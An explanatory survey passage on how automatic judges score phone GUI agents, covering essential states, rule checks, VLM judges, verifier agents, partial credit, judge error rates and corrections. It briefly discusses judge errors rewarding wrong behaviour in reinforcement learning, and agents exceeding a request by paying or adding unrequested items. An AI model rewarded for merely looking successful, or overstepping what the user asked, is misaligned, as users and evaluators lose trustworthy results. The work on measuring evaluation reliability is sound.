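An overpriced mouse in the basket looks much like the cheapest one, so a judge needs evidence from earlier in the attempt. LlamaTouch, a test set from 2024, checks whether the agent reached certain essential states. A3, short for Android Agent Arena, has a language model work out the essential states and compares the attempt with them step by step. An attempt succeeds only if the agent reached all of them. For the mouse task, the states might be a filtered list, a list sorted by price, a product page with a suitable rating and address, and a basket with one item.

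The result then depends on the list of states. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that A3 can be no more accurate than the model that divides the task into states. If the model left out the delivery address, an agent that chose a mouse the shop couldn't deliver would pass. If it required a filtered list, an agent that checked the rating on the product page would fail.

In *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts write the conditions for passing a task as rules about screen elements and taps. One task is to change the profile picture in the video app Bilibili to a random one. The rules require a tap inside an element labelled "Avatar" or "Change Avatar" and another inside one labelled "Shuffle", but the agent can reach those buttons by any route. Another task asks for the subway route between two stations in the map app Amap. The agent passes if a single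 screen has the public transport tab selected, the first station in the start field and the second in the destination field.

The experts based each set of rules on a person's recording of the task. They then tested the rules on at least five attempts by people and UI-TARS-1.5, and revised the rules wherever the program's verdict was wrong. The final judgement doesn't use a model, so the same trajectory always gets the same verdict.

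Such rules work best when the instruction specifies the answer, as it does with the two stations. For the mouse task, an expert could require taps on "4 stars and up", "Price: low to high" and "Add to basket". But an agent that did all this and added the advertised product would still pass, because no rule written in advance can specify the right mouse. The rules also need a structured record of each screen, which Chen and colleagues point out can be missing in apps that display web pages.

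MobileBench-OL has 1,080 tasks, all in Chinese apps. Of these, 310 are in 12 popular apps, 340 are in 68 less common ones, 60 are long tasks of at least 20 steps, and 60 require the agent to find functions hidden in menus or behind unlabelled icons. The other 310 repeat the popular-app tasks with artificial disruptions.

### When the last screen cannot settle the matter

Yang and colleagues divide their tasks by the evidence needed to judge them. In a state-related task, the last screen contains everything the judge needs. For example, looking up the current balance in the payment app Alipay is complete when the balance is on the screen, however the agent got there. In a process-related task, the agent must also have done something that the last screen doesn't show, such as applying a filter or setting an address. Their example is buying the cheapest wireless mouse. An agent that sorts by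 price and one that picks a mouse at random can both end on a page with a wireless mouse ready to buy.

For process-related tasks, ProBench adds a written list of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues have two ways of producing it:

- A program finds the smallest clickable element under each tap in the accessibility tree and copies its text and description. If both are empty, it uses the element's internal name, such as "filter_icon", and details of the elements inside it.
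- A model compares the screenshots from before and after the tap, with the tapped point marked, and describes in a short phrase what the tap did. If nothing changed, it reports an invalid click.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the instruction, the list and the last screenshot. For the mouse task, the list would include taps on "4 stars and up" and "Price: low to high". The program would record the second tap even if the page froze and the results stayed in the same order, whereas the model should detect that nothing happened. Neither the program nor the model gives the judge the product page from step 8, so the judge can't determine whether the agent checked the delivery address unless the basket repeats it.

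An agent could also sort the list and then tap the wrong item, so proof of sorting doesn't show that it chose the cheapest suitable mouse. Yang and colleagues require sorting because a choice from an unsorted list is effectively random. This requirement is fair if the shop sells hundreds of mice and the agent looks at only a few. In a shop with eight, an agent could compare every price without sorting, choose correctly, and still fail the task under this rule.

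The published percentages are consistent with 149 state-related and 68 process-related tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best agent overall, completed 45.6% of the state-related tasks and 27.9% of the process-related ones. Yang and colleagues took the 34 apps from SPA-Bench's list but excluded those that detect and block automated use, so the set omits some obstacles an agent would meet on a consumer's phone.

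### GRADE: evidence first, then a verdict

AndroidDaily relies more on written conditions. Many of its 350 instructions are vague, such as a request for a recently popular TV series to binge-watch. Sui and colleagues pair every instruction with a guideline that restates it as conditions a judge can check on the screen. Each guideline has three parts, shown in the table for the mouse task.

| Part of the guideline | What it covers | For the mouse task |
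|---|---|---|
| Required operations | The objects, limits and actions without which the task is incomplete | Choose the lowest-priced wireless mouse that has at least four stars and that the shop delivers to the given address; put one in the basket |
| Output quality | The quality of any text or other content the agent produces | If the agent reports its choice, the name and price match the basket |
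| Forbidden actions | Overstepping the request, unsafe actions and false ways of finishing | Do not place the order or pay |

A VLM judge called GRADE applies the guideline to the whole trajectory in two layers. The evidence layer collects what the screens show:

1. It takes the screens and actions in order and extracts whatever bears on the task: what the agent did, which facts a screen confirms, which item the agent is dealing with, how any comparison stands, and whether something is blocking progress.
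2. It adds each finding to a working memory that it carries through the trajectory.
3. It drops the uninformative steps and compiles the rest into an evidence bundle.

The verdict layer works from that bundle:

4. It checks the required operations, the output quality and the forbidden actions separately.
5. It combines the three results into a pass or a fail, with explicit rules for conflicting evidence. Under one of these arbitration rules, an unresolved obstacle can force a fail even if the agent seems to have met the other requirements.
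6. It reports the reasons, including which required operations the agent carried out and whether it did anything forbidden.

The most useful screen in the mouse task is the product page at step 8, because the rating and the delivery address may no longer be visible by step 10. GRADE should record them as confirmed facts when they appear and keep them for the verdict. Suppose the basket at step 10 shows a notice that the seller no longer delivers to this address, which contradicts the step 8 evidence for a pass. If the agent ignores the notice, the arbitration rule allows GRADE to fail the attempt. An agent that goes on to pay would also fail, even though it completed every required operation.

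The two layers can go wrong in different ways. If the evidence layer misreads 3.4 stars as 4.3, the verdict can be wrong even though the reasoning behind it is sound. The person who writes a guideline still has to resolve any ambiguity in the instruction, although Sui and colleagues write that guidelines effectively eliminate subjective ambiguity. If the writer decides that "cheapest" excludes delivery charges, an agent that sensibly included them will fail.

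AndroidDaily covers transport, shopping, local services, entertainment, social media and other everyday uses. About half its tasks (173) involve finding information or making a decision, 99 involve creating content or communicating, and 78 are practical operations such as bookings and purchases. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks have at least three constraints.

### Five judges and a vote

AutoJudge, the evaluator for Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real, uses the same decision criteria for every task. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, five VLM judges independently receive the instruction and the complete trajectory, with every action matched to its screenshot. Each judge gives a short reason and labels the attempt as a pass, a failure or an environment error, and the majority label becomes the result.

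Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 99% of the time. But the judges all look at the same screens, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. All five could miss a small "sponsored" label above the chosen mouse and agree on the wrong verdict. Disagreement can reveal an ambiguous instruction, for example when three judges pass an attempt and two fail it because they understood "cheapest" differently. Five votes over three labels can also split two, two and one, so a tester needs another rule for attempts with no majority.

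AutoJudge doesn't need a guideline for every task, so tasks are easier to add, but each judge has to infer from the instruction what success requires. For the mouse task, it would have to infer that the address on the product page matters.

MobileWorld-Real has 409 human-written tasks based on everyday needs. They cover content, local services, productivity, shopping, device settings, finance and social communication. The Alibaba team labels nearly half of them hard. It avoided tasks that depend on a particular past order, basket or bank card, because testers can't reliably recreate those conditions.

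The table gives the sizes of the test sets. Wu and colleagues supply the figures for A3 and LlamaTouch.

| Test set | Tasks | Apps | Language of the apps | Main evidence for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench | 340 | 68 | English and Chinese | Required text, then screenshots and actions |
| LlamaTouch | 496 | 57 | No Chinese apps | Essential states |
| A3 | 201 | 20 | No Chinese apps | Essential states chosen by a model |
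| MobileBench-OL | 1,080 | 80 | Chinese | Rules about screen elements and taps |
| ProBench | Over 200 | 34 | English and Chinese | Last screenshot, plus a list of actions where needed |
| AndroidDaily | 350 | 94 | English and Chinese | Whole trajectory and a guideline for each task |
| MobileWorld-Real | 409 | 104 | Chinese | Whole trajectory and five votes |

### Does the agent have to declare that it has finished?

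Test sets differ on whether an agent succeeds if it completes a task but never stops. SPA-Bench counts this as a success and records the failure to stop separately. In MobileBench-OL and ProBench, an attempt succeeds only if the agent declares the task complete.

Requiring agents to declare a task finished would lower some scores in SPA-Bench and leave others unchanged. The agent SeeAct completed 39.3% of single-app English tasks. It stopped by itself in 20.0% of its attempts, and 90% of those were successful. Another 77.3% ran to the step limit, and in 27.6% of those SeeAct had done the task. If success required a declaration, its score would fall to 18.0%, and it would drop from fourth to last among the seven agents built on GPT-4o. The leading agent, M3A, would keep its 64.0%, because none of its successes came from attempts that ran to the limit.

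ProBench gives an agent credit for a task only if it declares the task complete. A small model called UI-R1-E-3B never did this and scored zero on every task, including those it had done correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also failed to stop when asked for New York apartments with three bedrooms. It applied the filter, didn't recognise that it had finished, and kept tapping the filter button. Requiring a declaration makes sense for a consumer product, since an agent that carries on may undo its work or do something the user never wanted. But the score combines the ability to do a task with the ability to stop, and a tester who wants to know why an agent failed needs to report the two separately.

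### Checking the account or the phone afterwards

Screenshots may not be enough even if the judge reads every one. An email app can display "Sent" and then fail to deliver the message, and a file can end up in the wrong folder without the last screen showing it. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check the results of each attempt. Depending on the task, the program looks for an email to the right recipient, a file of the expected size or content, a calendar event or a changed phone setting. Some tasks need several of these checks. If the task is to find a film in an app, look up its release details and email a summary, the program can examine the sent message.

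PhoneHarness lets agents run commands on the phone and use outside tools as well as tap the screen. Its scores therefore don't measure GUI agents alone, but most of its checks would work equally well for an agent that only taps. Checking whether the agent called a certain tool gives weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues found failed runs in which the agent had called a tool but not verified its effect on the phone. They scored 124 tasks from a pool of 181. Their benchmark also includes a subset of 45 tasks in real apps, 14 in mock apps and 30 exploratory safety tasks.

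A check run after the task finds only what the tester thought to look for. If the task is to email a landlord, a program that confirms the email was sent won't detect a second copy sent to someone else unless it also examines the other sent messages. Some of PhoneHarness's safety checks look for this kind of unintended effect. The tester also needs to know the app's state before the run, because a new receipts folder isn't evidence of success if an earlier attempt created it.

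For the mouse task, the tester could sign in to the same account on another phone, check the basket for the product and quantity, and check the order history to see whether the agent had paid. Confirming that the mouse was the cheapest would require another search.

### Letting the judge use the app

A second agent can do that search. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that work this way. In ProRe, a general model decides what needs checking, and a specialised agent operates the environment to check it. ProRe then compares what the trajectory seems to show with what the agent found. In VAGEN, the paper's own system, a single verifier agent examines the recorded trajectory first and operates the app only if the recording is inconclusive.

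VAGEN's verifier works in three stages. It begins with the last screenshot and a summary of the earlier actions, which leaves out the first agent's plans and opinions so that a mistaken claim of success doesn't influence the verdict. If this evidence isn't enough, the verifier selects earlier screenshots to view. If it still can't decide, it operates the environment itself. It returns a pass or a fail, with low, medium or high confidence.

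For the mouse task, the last screenshot shows that the basket holds one mouse, and the summary mentions the filter and the sorting. The verifier would retrieve the product page from step 8 to confirm the rating and the address. It could then search the shop again for a cheaper mouse the agent overlooked. Judges that work only from the recording cannot do this, because the cheaper mouse may never have appeared on screen.

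Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is often easier than doing it. To buy a book, an agent has to search, order and pay, but a verifier only has to open the order page. On AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often as a verifier than as an agent and needed fewer steps on average (16.5 instead of 23.6). The argument is weaker for the mouse task. A verifier can easily see that the basket contains a mouse, but it has to repeat most of the original work to confirm that no cheaper one exists.

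Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN in sandboxes, not in live commercial apps, where inspecting the app can have side effects. Opening an email marks it as read, viewing products can change later recommendations, and a stray tap can place an order. When they run several verifications one after another, they limit the verifier to actions that only read information. A tester would need the same limit for every verification on a real account. In a shopping app, the verifier also has to act before prices change.

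The kind of app largely determines which of the two approaches is possible.

| Kind of app or task | Program checks the account or phone afterwards | Judge operates the app |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Usually possible if the program can sign in to the account; it can read recipients, attachments and event times | Opens the sent folder or the event |
| File storage | Usually possible if the service gives account holders an interface for programs; it can list folders and sharing permissions | Opens the folder and its sharing page |
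| Phone settings and local files | Possible, often through ADB | Opens the settings or file manager |
| Shopping and food delivery | Rarely possible before payment; afterwards a confirmation email may help | Opens the basket or order page and repeats the search |
| Travel | Rarely possible before booking; afterwards a confirmation email may help | Opens the booking and repeats the search with the same dates |
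| Questions about live information | Nothing to check, because the task changes nothing | Looks up the answer again, though it may have changed |

A judge that opens the app and a program that reads the stored data both work best for tasks that leave a lasting result. If the task is to put a computer mouse in a shopping basket without paying, a judge that opens the app is usually the only automatic way to get evidence beyond the recording of the agent's run. For an email task, a program that reads the mailbox costs less to run and gives the same answer every time.

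### Partial credit

If tasks are scored only as complete or incomplete, an agent that fails a 30-step task at the last step gets the same zero as one that never opened the app. Partial scores distinguish the two by counting how many of a task's conditions the agent met. One of MobileBench-OL's long tasks is to search for four named books in a reading app and follow each author, which takes a person 31 steps. On the 60 long tasks, Wu and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed only 15.00% but met 45.25% of the conditions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed none but met 7.27% and 16.30% of the conditions respectively, a difference that developers would not see from completion scores alone.

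An agent can meet every condition of a task and still not complete it, because it never declares that it is done. In the main group of tasks, UI-TARS-7B met 57.06% of the conditions and completed 46.77% of the tasks. Most of this gap of about ten points came from the 7.42% of tasks in which it met every condition but didn't declare that it was done. On the long tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a gap of 30 points, and only 3.33 of them came from this failure to stop.

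Partial scores can also rank two agents in the opposite order from task completion. In the same main group, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B met 13.33% of the conditions and CogAgent-9B met 4.30%, but CogAgent completed 4.19% of the tasks and OS-Atlas completed 2.58%. The Alibaba team found a similar reversal on OSWorld-v2, a set of long desktop tasks. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Qwen-UI-Agent had a partial score of 40.0% and completed 13.9%. The differences in completed tasks are small in both cases, but they show that an agent with a clearly higher partial score may not complete more tasks.

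The choice of conditions can cause larger distortions. Suppose a tester gives one point each for searching, filtering by rating, sorting by price, choosing the right mouse and leaving exactly one item in the basket. An agent that does everything correctly but adds the advertised product gets four points out of five. An agent that reads through a short list and picks the right mouse without filtering or sorting gets three, even though the user would much prefer its result.

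Partial credit is easiest to defend when each part of the task is useful by itself. A user who asked an agent to follow four authors still benefits if it follows three, but a user who wanted a mouse gains nothing from a correctly sorted list. A tester can account for this by giving points only for results the user would value, and no points at all if the agent did something forbidden. Under that rule, an agent would score 75% for following three of the four authors, and zero for choosing the wrong mouse even if it sorted the list correctly.

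## How often are the judges wrong?

A judge can distort a live test's success rate by passing a failed attempt (a false positive), such as one that leaves an overpriced mouse in the basket, or by failing a successful one (a false negative). Researchers measure both kinds of error by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of trajectories.

### Thirty judges on the same 931 attempts

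*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of this kind for phone agents. Its test set, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 trajectories by four agents on 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks, covering 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the trajectories, with two to four people on each, and discussed their disagreements. They counted 492 successes and 439 failures.

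The team combined six judging methods with five models, which gave 30 judges. Two methods came from A3, its check of essential states and a version that looks only at the last screen. The third was SPA-Bench's model stage without the check for required text. AndroidArena's method works mainly from a text record of actions and screen elements. AgentRewardBench's method, designed for web agents, uses the last screenshot and a summary of the steps. The team wrote a simple sixth method, which gives the model the instruction, the actions and up to 48 reduced screenshots, spaced evenly through the attempt. A short prompt tells the model to judge the outcome and be neither too strict nor too lenient.

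| Accuracy (%) | Simple method | SPA-Bench | AgentRewardBench | AndroidArena | A3, essential states | A3, last screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.7 | 80.1 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.9 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 78.1 |

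The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, while a judge that passed every trajectory would have scored 52.8%. The simple method was the most accurate with three of the five models and within 1.2 percentage points of the best with the other two, so a more elaborate procedure brought no dependable gain. The results don't show that simple judges are better, because with GPT-5-mini the simple method beat the SPA-Bench method by only one or two trajectories.

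One reason may be that the simple judge nearly always saw every screen, since only 12 of the 931 trajectories had more than 48. Legibility also mattered. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly large screenshots and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. Even with just three full-size screenshots, it was right 87.1% of the time.

All the trajectories came from real apps running on emulated phones, without real users' accounts. They therefore provide little evidence of how well judges handle expired logins, personalised offers and other disruptions in live tests.

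### Lenient judges and strict ones

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. The next table gives both error rates for the GPT and Qwen judges, calculated from the accuracy and recall that Wang and colleagues report. (Recall is the share of real successes that a judge passes.)

| Method | GPT-5-mini: failures passed (%) | GPT-5-mini: successes failed (%) | Qwen: failures passed (%) | Qwen: successes failed (%) |
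|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 14 | 5 | 22 | 8 |
| SPA-Bench | 15 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| AgentRewardBench | 9 | 25 | 27 | 5 |
| AndroidArena | 12 | 11 | 23 | 9 |
| A3, essential states | 6 | 36 | 22 | 18 |
| A3, last screen | 7 | 38 | 20 | 17 |

Qwen was lenient with every method, meaning it was more likely to pass a failure than to reject a success. GPT-5-mini passed fewer failures than Qwen with every method. It was still lenient with the SPA-Bench and simple methods, but it was strict with the two A3 methods, rejecting more than a third of the successes.

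To find errors caused by the model rather than the method, the team looked at trajectories that at least four of the five borrowed methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 of these, including 30 false negatives. With Qwen, there were 78, including 71 false positives. Only 22 trajectories were misjudged this way with both models.

GPT's false negatives most often came from relying too much on the last screen. In one attempt, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges failed it. In other attempts, the judges applied a stricter standard than the task did. For the instruction "Start chatting in message", they required a sent message, although the benchmark required only an open conversation screen. Some changes never appeared on any screen, such as when an agent added songs to a queue without opening the queue.

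Most of Qwen's false positives involved ignored conditions or unfinished work, with 27 cases of each. It accepted any car park when the user had asked for the nearest one, and it accepted a note that the agent had typed but not saved. Both models also accepted screens that only looked right. One agent reached a page of flights from Hong Kong to London on the correct date, and the judges passed it although it never reported which flight was cheapest. A judge could make the same error with a shopping basket that contains an overpriced mouse.

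These shared errors limit how much voting can help. If a model makes the same mistake under four different procedures, five copies of that model following one procedure will probably make it too. A panel of different models is more likely to catch it.

### What wrong verdicts do to rankings and to training

To see how judges' errors affect a leaderboard, Wang and colleagues ranked 24 entries, one for each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks, first by the human labels and then by each judge's verdicts. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the most accurate judge but only 0.69 for AndroidArena's method with Claude, and individual entries moved by up to 13 places.

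A judge can rank agents well and still give them badly wrong scores. The SPA-Bench method with Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.92, but its success rates were off by 17.3 points on average because it overestimated every agent's success. Ranking was also fairly easy in this test because the true success rates ranged from 13.7% to 88.6%, whereas the leading agents on a real leaderboard may be a few points apart.

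The best predictor of a faithful ranking was F1, which combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes the judge passed, FP is the number of false positives, and FN is the number of false negatives. Precision, the share of the judge's passes that were real successes, had no predictive value. A very strict judge can have high precision and still rank agents poorly, because it marks so many successes as failures.

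Developers also use judges to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a reward for each attempt the judge marks as a success. A wrong verdict can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The team trained the same model, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, four times on AndroidWorld's easy tasks and changed only the source of the reward. A program that reads the phone's stored data then scored all four agents. The table gives each agent's best result during training.

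| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the reward (%) | Easy tasks completed (%) | All 116 tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's own state check | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| Simple method, GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| Simple method, GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Simple method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 |

Less accurate judges produced weaker agents. The state check had an unfair advantage because the same program set the training reward and scored the final test, but the order of the other three is informative. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, and the agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, perhaps because 93.7% of GPT-5.2's passes were correct, compared with 80.2% of Qwen's. That lead is weak evidence because it comes from comparing each agent's best point in training. At the end of training, both agents scored 25.9% on the full set.

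### Validation on live apps

Sui and colleagues tested AndroidDaily's judge, GRADE, on 879 attempts in live commercial apps by the agents in their study. People labeled the attempts in three successive rounds. With Gemini 3 Pro as its model, GRADE agreed with 87.37% of the labels. The team then replaced only the model.

| Model in GRADE | Successes passed | Failures failed | False positives | False negatives | Agreement (%) | Judged success rate (%) |
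|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 188 | 580 | 86 | 25 | 87.37 | 31.2 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 195 | 545 | 121 | 18 | 84.19 | 35.9 |
| Seed1.8 | 175 | 561 | 105 | 38 | 83.73 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 193 | 515 | 151 | 20 | 80.55 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 190 | 387 | 279 | 23 | 65.64 | 53.4 |

According to the labels, 213 of the 879 attempts succeeded, or 24.2%. Every model judge reported a higher success rate. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, at 31.2%, but 86 of the 274 attempts it passed, almost a third, were labeled failures. GPT-4o's rate was more than double the labeled one. A judge that marked every attempt a failure would have agreed with 75.8% of the labels, ten percentage points more than GPT-4o did, so an agreement figure means little without the success rate.

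Most of the false positives occurred because the model overlooked a small error on a screen, such as a wrong item or an unmet condition. GRADE's verdict layer removed some of them. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro produced 106 false positives and 28 false negatives.

AutoJudge, Alibaba's panel of five, did better in its own validation. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* compares it with human labels on 666 attempts on real phones and finds 92.8% agreement, with environment errors counted as a separate verdict. People had labelled 471 of the attempts as successes and 166 as failures by the agent. AutoJudge passed 17 of those failures and failed 15 of those successes, so its errors almost cancelled out. With environment errors left out, it would have reported a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 73.9% from the human labels. But it passed about 10% of failures and rejected only about 3% of successes,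 so it would overstate the success rate of a weak agent, which fails more often.

Alibaba's team asked experts to review the cases where AutoJudge and the original annotator disagreed, and the experts sided with AutoJudge more often than with the annotator. The team therefore considers 92.8% a conservative estimate. That may be right, but reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal cases where AutoJudge and the annotator made the same mistake.

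SPA-Bench reports F1 scores against human verdicts of 0.926 on single-app English tasks, 0.884 on single-app Chinese tasks and 0.845 on cross-app tasks, all with GPT-4o as the model. GRADE's counts give an F1 of only 0.77, but the comparison is unfair to GRADE. F1 falls when successes are rare, because there are then more failures, and so more false positives, for each success. With the same error rates, GRADE's F1 would have been 0.88 if half of the attempts in its sample had succeeded.

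GPT-4o's poor results in GRADE are harder to reconcile with SPA-Bench's figures. Even with equal numbers of successes and failures, its error rates in GRADE would give an F1 of only 0.77. SPA-Bench's text check filters out many failures before they reach GPT-4o, and its tasks usually have a definite final screen, whereas many of AndroidDaily's instructions are vague. A judge's validation figures therefore apply only to the set of tasks they were measured on, and a new benchmark that reuses the judge has to measure them again.

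### One screen at a time, or the whole attempt

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge should consider each screen separately. The benchmark runs on an iPhone simulator with 26 apps that imitate commercial ones, and each task has a list of criteria. One version of the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, read the whole trajectory. The other judged each step separately, along with the agent's action and reasoning, and counted a criterion as met if any single step seemed to satisfy it. Four people labelled 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6.

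| Agreement with people | Whole trajectory | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Task verdicts that matched (%) | 89 | 80 |
| Cohen's kappa, task verdicts | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa, single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria wrongly counted as met | 79 | 188 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It allows a fairer comparison between samples with different success rates, although those rates still affect it. GRADE's counts give a kappa of 0.69 and AutoJudge's give 0.83.

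The step-by-step judge was too lenient because it never deducted a point it had awarded. For example, an agent that put the right mouse in the basket and later removed it would keep the credit. The whole-trajectory judge made no errors in determining whether the agent had tapped a given button, but it was wrong on about 15% of the criteria about a report or an answer.

Using a larger model as the judge didn't improve agreement. The full-size GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa of six judge models, 0.51, because it rejected 27 successes, though it accepted only one failure. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappa, 0.79.

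Newer judges can do much better under favourable conditions. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same simulated apps, Claude Sonnet 5 matched human verdicts on 97.0% of 100 attempts, with a kappa of 0.94. The judge was also given the answers, such as the restaurant and party size the user had in mind. To give a judge the same help in a live shop, somebody would have to find the cheapest suitable mouse at the time of the run.

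### People disagree too

All these figures are measured against human labels, which also contain errors. In MobileJudgeBench, two annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time before discussion. If the annotators were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 94% of the time. The best automatic judge, at 90.9%, is only about three percentage points below that estimate for a single annotator.

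People do far worse on difficult cases. Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous attempts. Each agreed with the expert label on 56% to 67% of the attempts with the written guidelines, and on 49% to 60% without them. GRADE agreed with the label on 73% with the guidelines and 72% without.

With the guidelines, people agreed more with the experts but less with one another. Average agreement between pairs of the five fell from 74.4% without guidelines to 70.4% with them. Without guidelines, people tended to accept attempts that looked plausible, so they made the same mistakes. If a benchmark reports only how well its annotators agreed, that agreement may therefore reflect shared mistakes. The result also counts against the claim that written guidelines effectively eliminate ambiguity, since pairs of people who had them still disagreed on roughly three cases in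 ten.

### Correcting a success rate

Once the two error rates are known, a little algebra converts a judged success rate into an estimate of the true one. Let t be the true rate, r the judged rate, α the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and β the share of successful attempts that it fails. The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognises and the failures it lets through:

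r = t(1 − β) + (1 − t)α

Solving for t gives:

t = (r − α) / (1 − α − β)

In GRADE's sample, 86 of 666 failed runs were judged successful, so α is 12.9%, and 25 of 213 successful runs were judged failures, so β is 11.7%. With a true success rate t of 24.2%, the first equation gives the judged rate of 31.2%.

The second equation can then be applied to AndroidDaily's published scores. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, a weak agent, scored 19.0%, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.0%:

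Weak agent: t = (0.190 − 0.129) / 0.753 = 8.1%

Strong agent: t = (0.620 − 0.129) / 0.753 = 65.1%

Correcting for the judge's errors cuts the weak agent's score by more than half, because most of its attempts fail and the judge can wrongly pass any of them. The strong agent's score rises by three points. At these error rates, the judge overstates true success rates below about 52% and understates those above it. It also shrinks every gap between agents by a quarter, but doesn't change their order.

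The formula assumes that α and β are the same for every agent, but AndroidDaily's results cast doubt on that. An agent that completed no tasks should still score about 12.9%, yet MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%, which gives a true rate of −4.3% under the formula. Chance could explain the shortfall, but a more likely reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating one action until time runs out, which a judge seldom mistakes for success. Strong agents more often fail at the last condition, after an otherwise convincing attempt.

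If GRADE passed 5% of the weak agent's failures and 20% of the strong agent's, with β unchanged, the corrected scores would be 16.8% and 61.5%. These are close to the published scores, and the correction based on average error rates would have made the weak agent's score less accurate. Results from iOSWorld suggest that errors do vary by agent. Jang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 89% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 81% by GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two figures are based on 32 attempts each and on less carefully checked labels, so the true differences may be smaller.

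False negatives matter more at the top of a leaderboard. On MobileWorld-Real's 409 tasks, Qwen-UI-Agent scored 92.2% and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro scored 88.7%, a difference of about 14 tasks. At the error rates from its validation, AutoJudge would misjudge about 15 of Qwen-UI-Agent's attempts alone, including about 12 successes that it would mark as failures. The ranking may well be right, but AutoJudge's verdicts can't establish it unless someone checks the individual attempts.

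### Does a judge favour its own family?

A judge may recognise and prefer the habits of a model from the same company. This could affect AndroidDaily, because its judge and its two highest-scoring agents are all Gemini models. Error counts for individual agents would show whether the judge favours the Gemini agents, but Sui and colleagues do not publish them.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.0%, and the best agent from another company, Seed1.8, scored 46.3%. For the two agents to be equally good, the formula implies that GRADE would have had to pass about 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures, more than three times its average rate. A bias that strong seems unlikely, though a weaker one could account for part of the lead.

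The direct evidence, from iOSWorld, suggests that judges don't favor agents from their own developer. Jang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rejudge about 510 attempts by two OpenAI agents, which GPT-5.4 Mini had already judged. Gemini's pass rate was three percentage points higher on average. Gemini passed fewer of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts than GPT-5.4 Mini did (35.2% against 39.1%), so it isn't simply the more lenient judge. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own attempts more strictly than most of the other judges did.

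When Ning and colleagues rescored all their agents' attempts, including those by two Claude models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of Claude Sonnet 5, 96.4% of the task verdicts stayed the same. This does not rule out favouritism in other judges, particularly where vague instructions leave more to the judge's discretion. Rescoring AndroidDaily with one of the Seed models would be an inexpensive test, because the trajectories already exist.

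### What a benchmark should publish about its judge

Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the judge's reliability next to the agents' scores. Readers need four counts (successes passed, failures failed, false positives and false negatives) rather than a single agreement figure, because accuracy, precision, F1 and the correction can all be calculated from them. They need these counts for each agent as well as in total. They also need the exact version of the judge model and its prompt, since changing only the model moved GRADE's judged rate from 31.2% to 53.4%. The benchmark should also state how it chose the attempts for labelling and how often the annotators disagreed.

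Measuring a judge's error rate separately for each agent requires a lot of human labelling. To estimate a false positive rate of about 13% to within five points either way, a tester needs some 170 failed attempts. Gemini 3 Flash had only about 130 failed attempts on the whole of AndroidDaily, so even if people labelled all of its attempts, the estimate would still be less precise than that.

Experts can reduce their work by checking only the attempts that the judge passes. In GRADE's sample, they would have checked 274 attempts instead of 879. If they had caught every false positive, only the 25 false negatives would have remained as errors, and the reported success rate would have been 21.4%, less than three points below the true rate. This saves less work as agents improve, because the judge passes more of their attempts. For a strong agent, experts would have fewer attempts to check if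 they reviewed the ones the judge fails, and they would recover the successes it missed.

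## What changes in live apps between test runs, and what can be held fixed?

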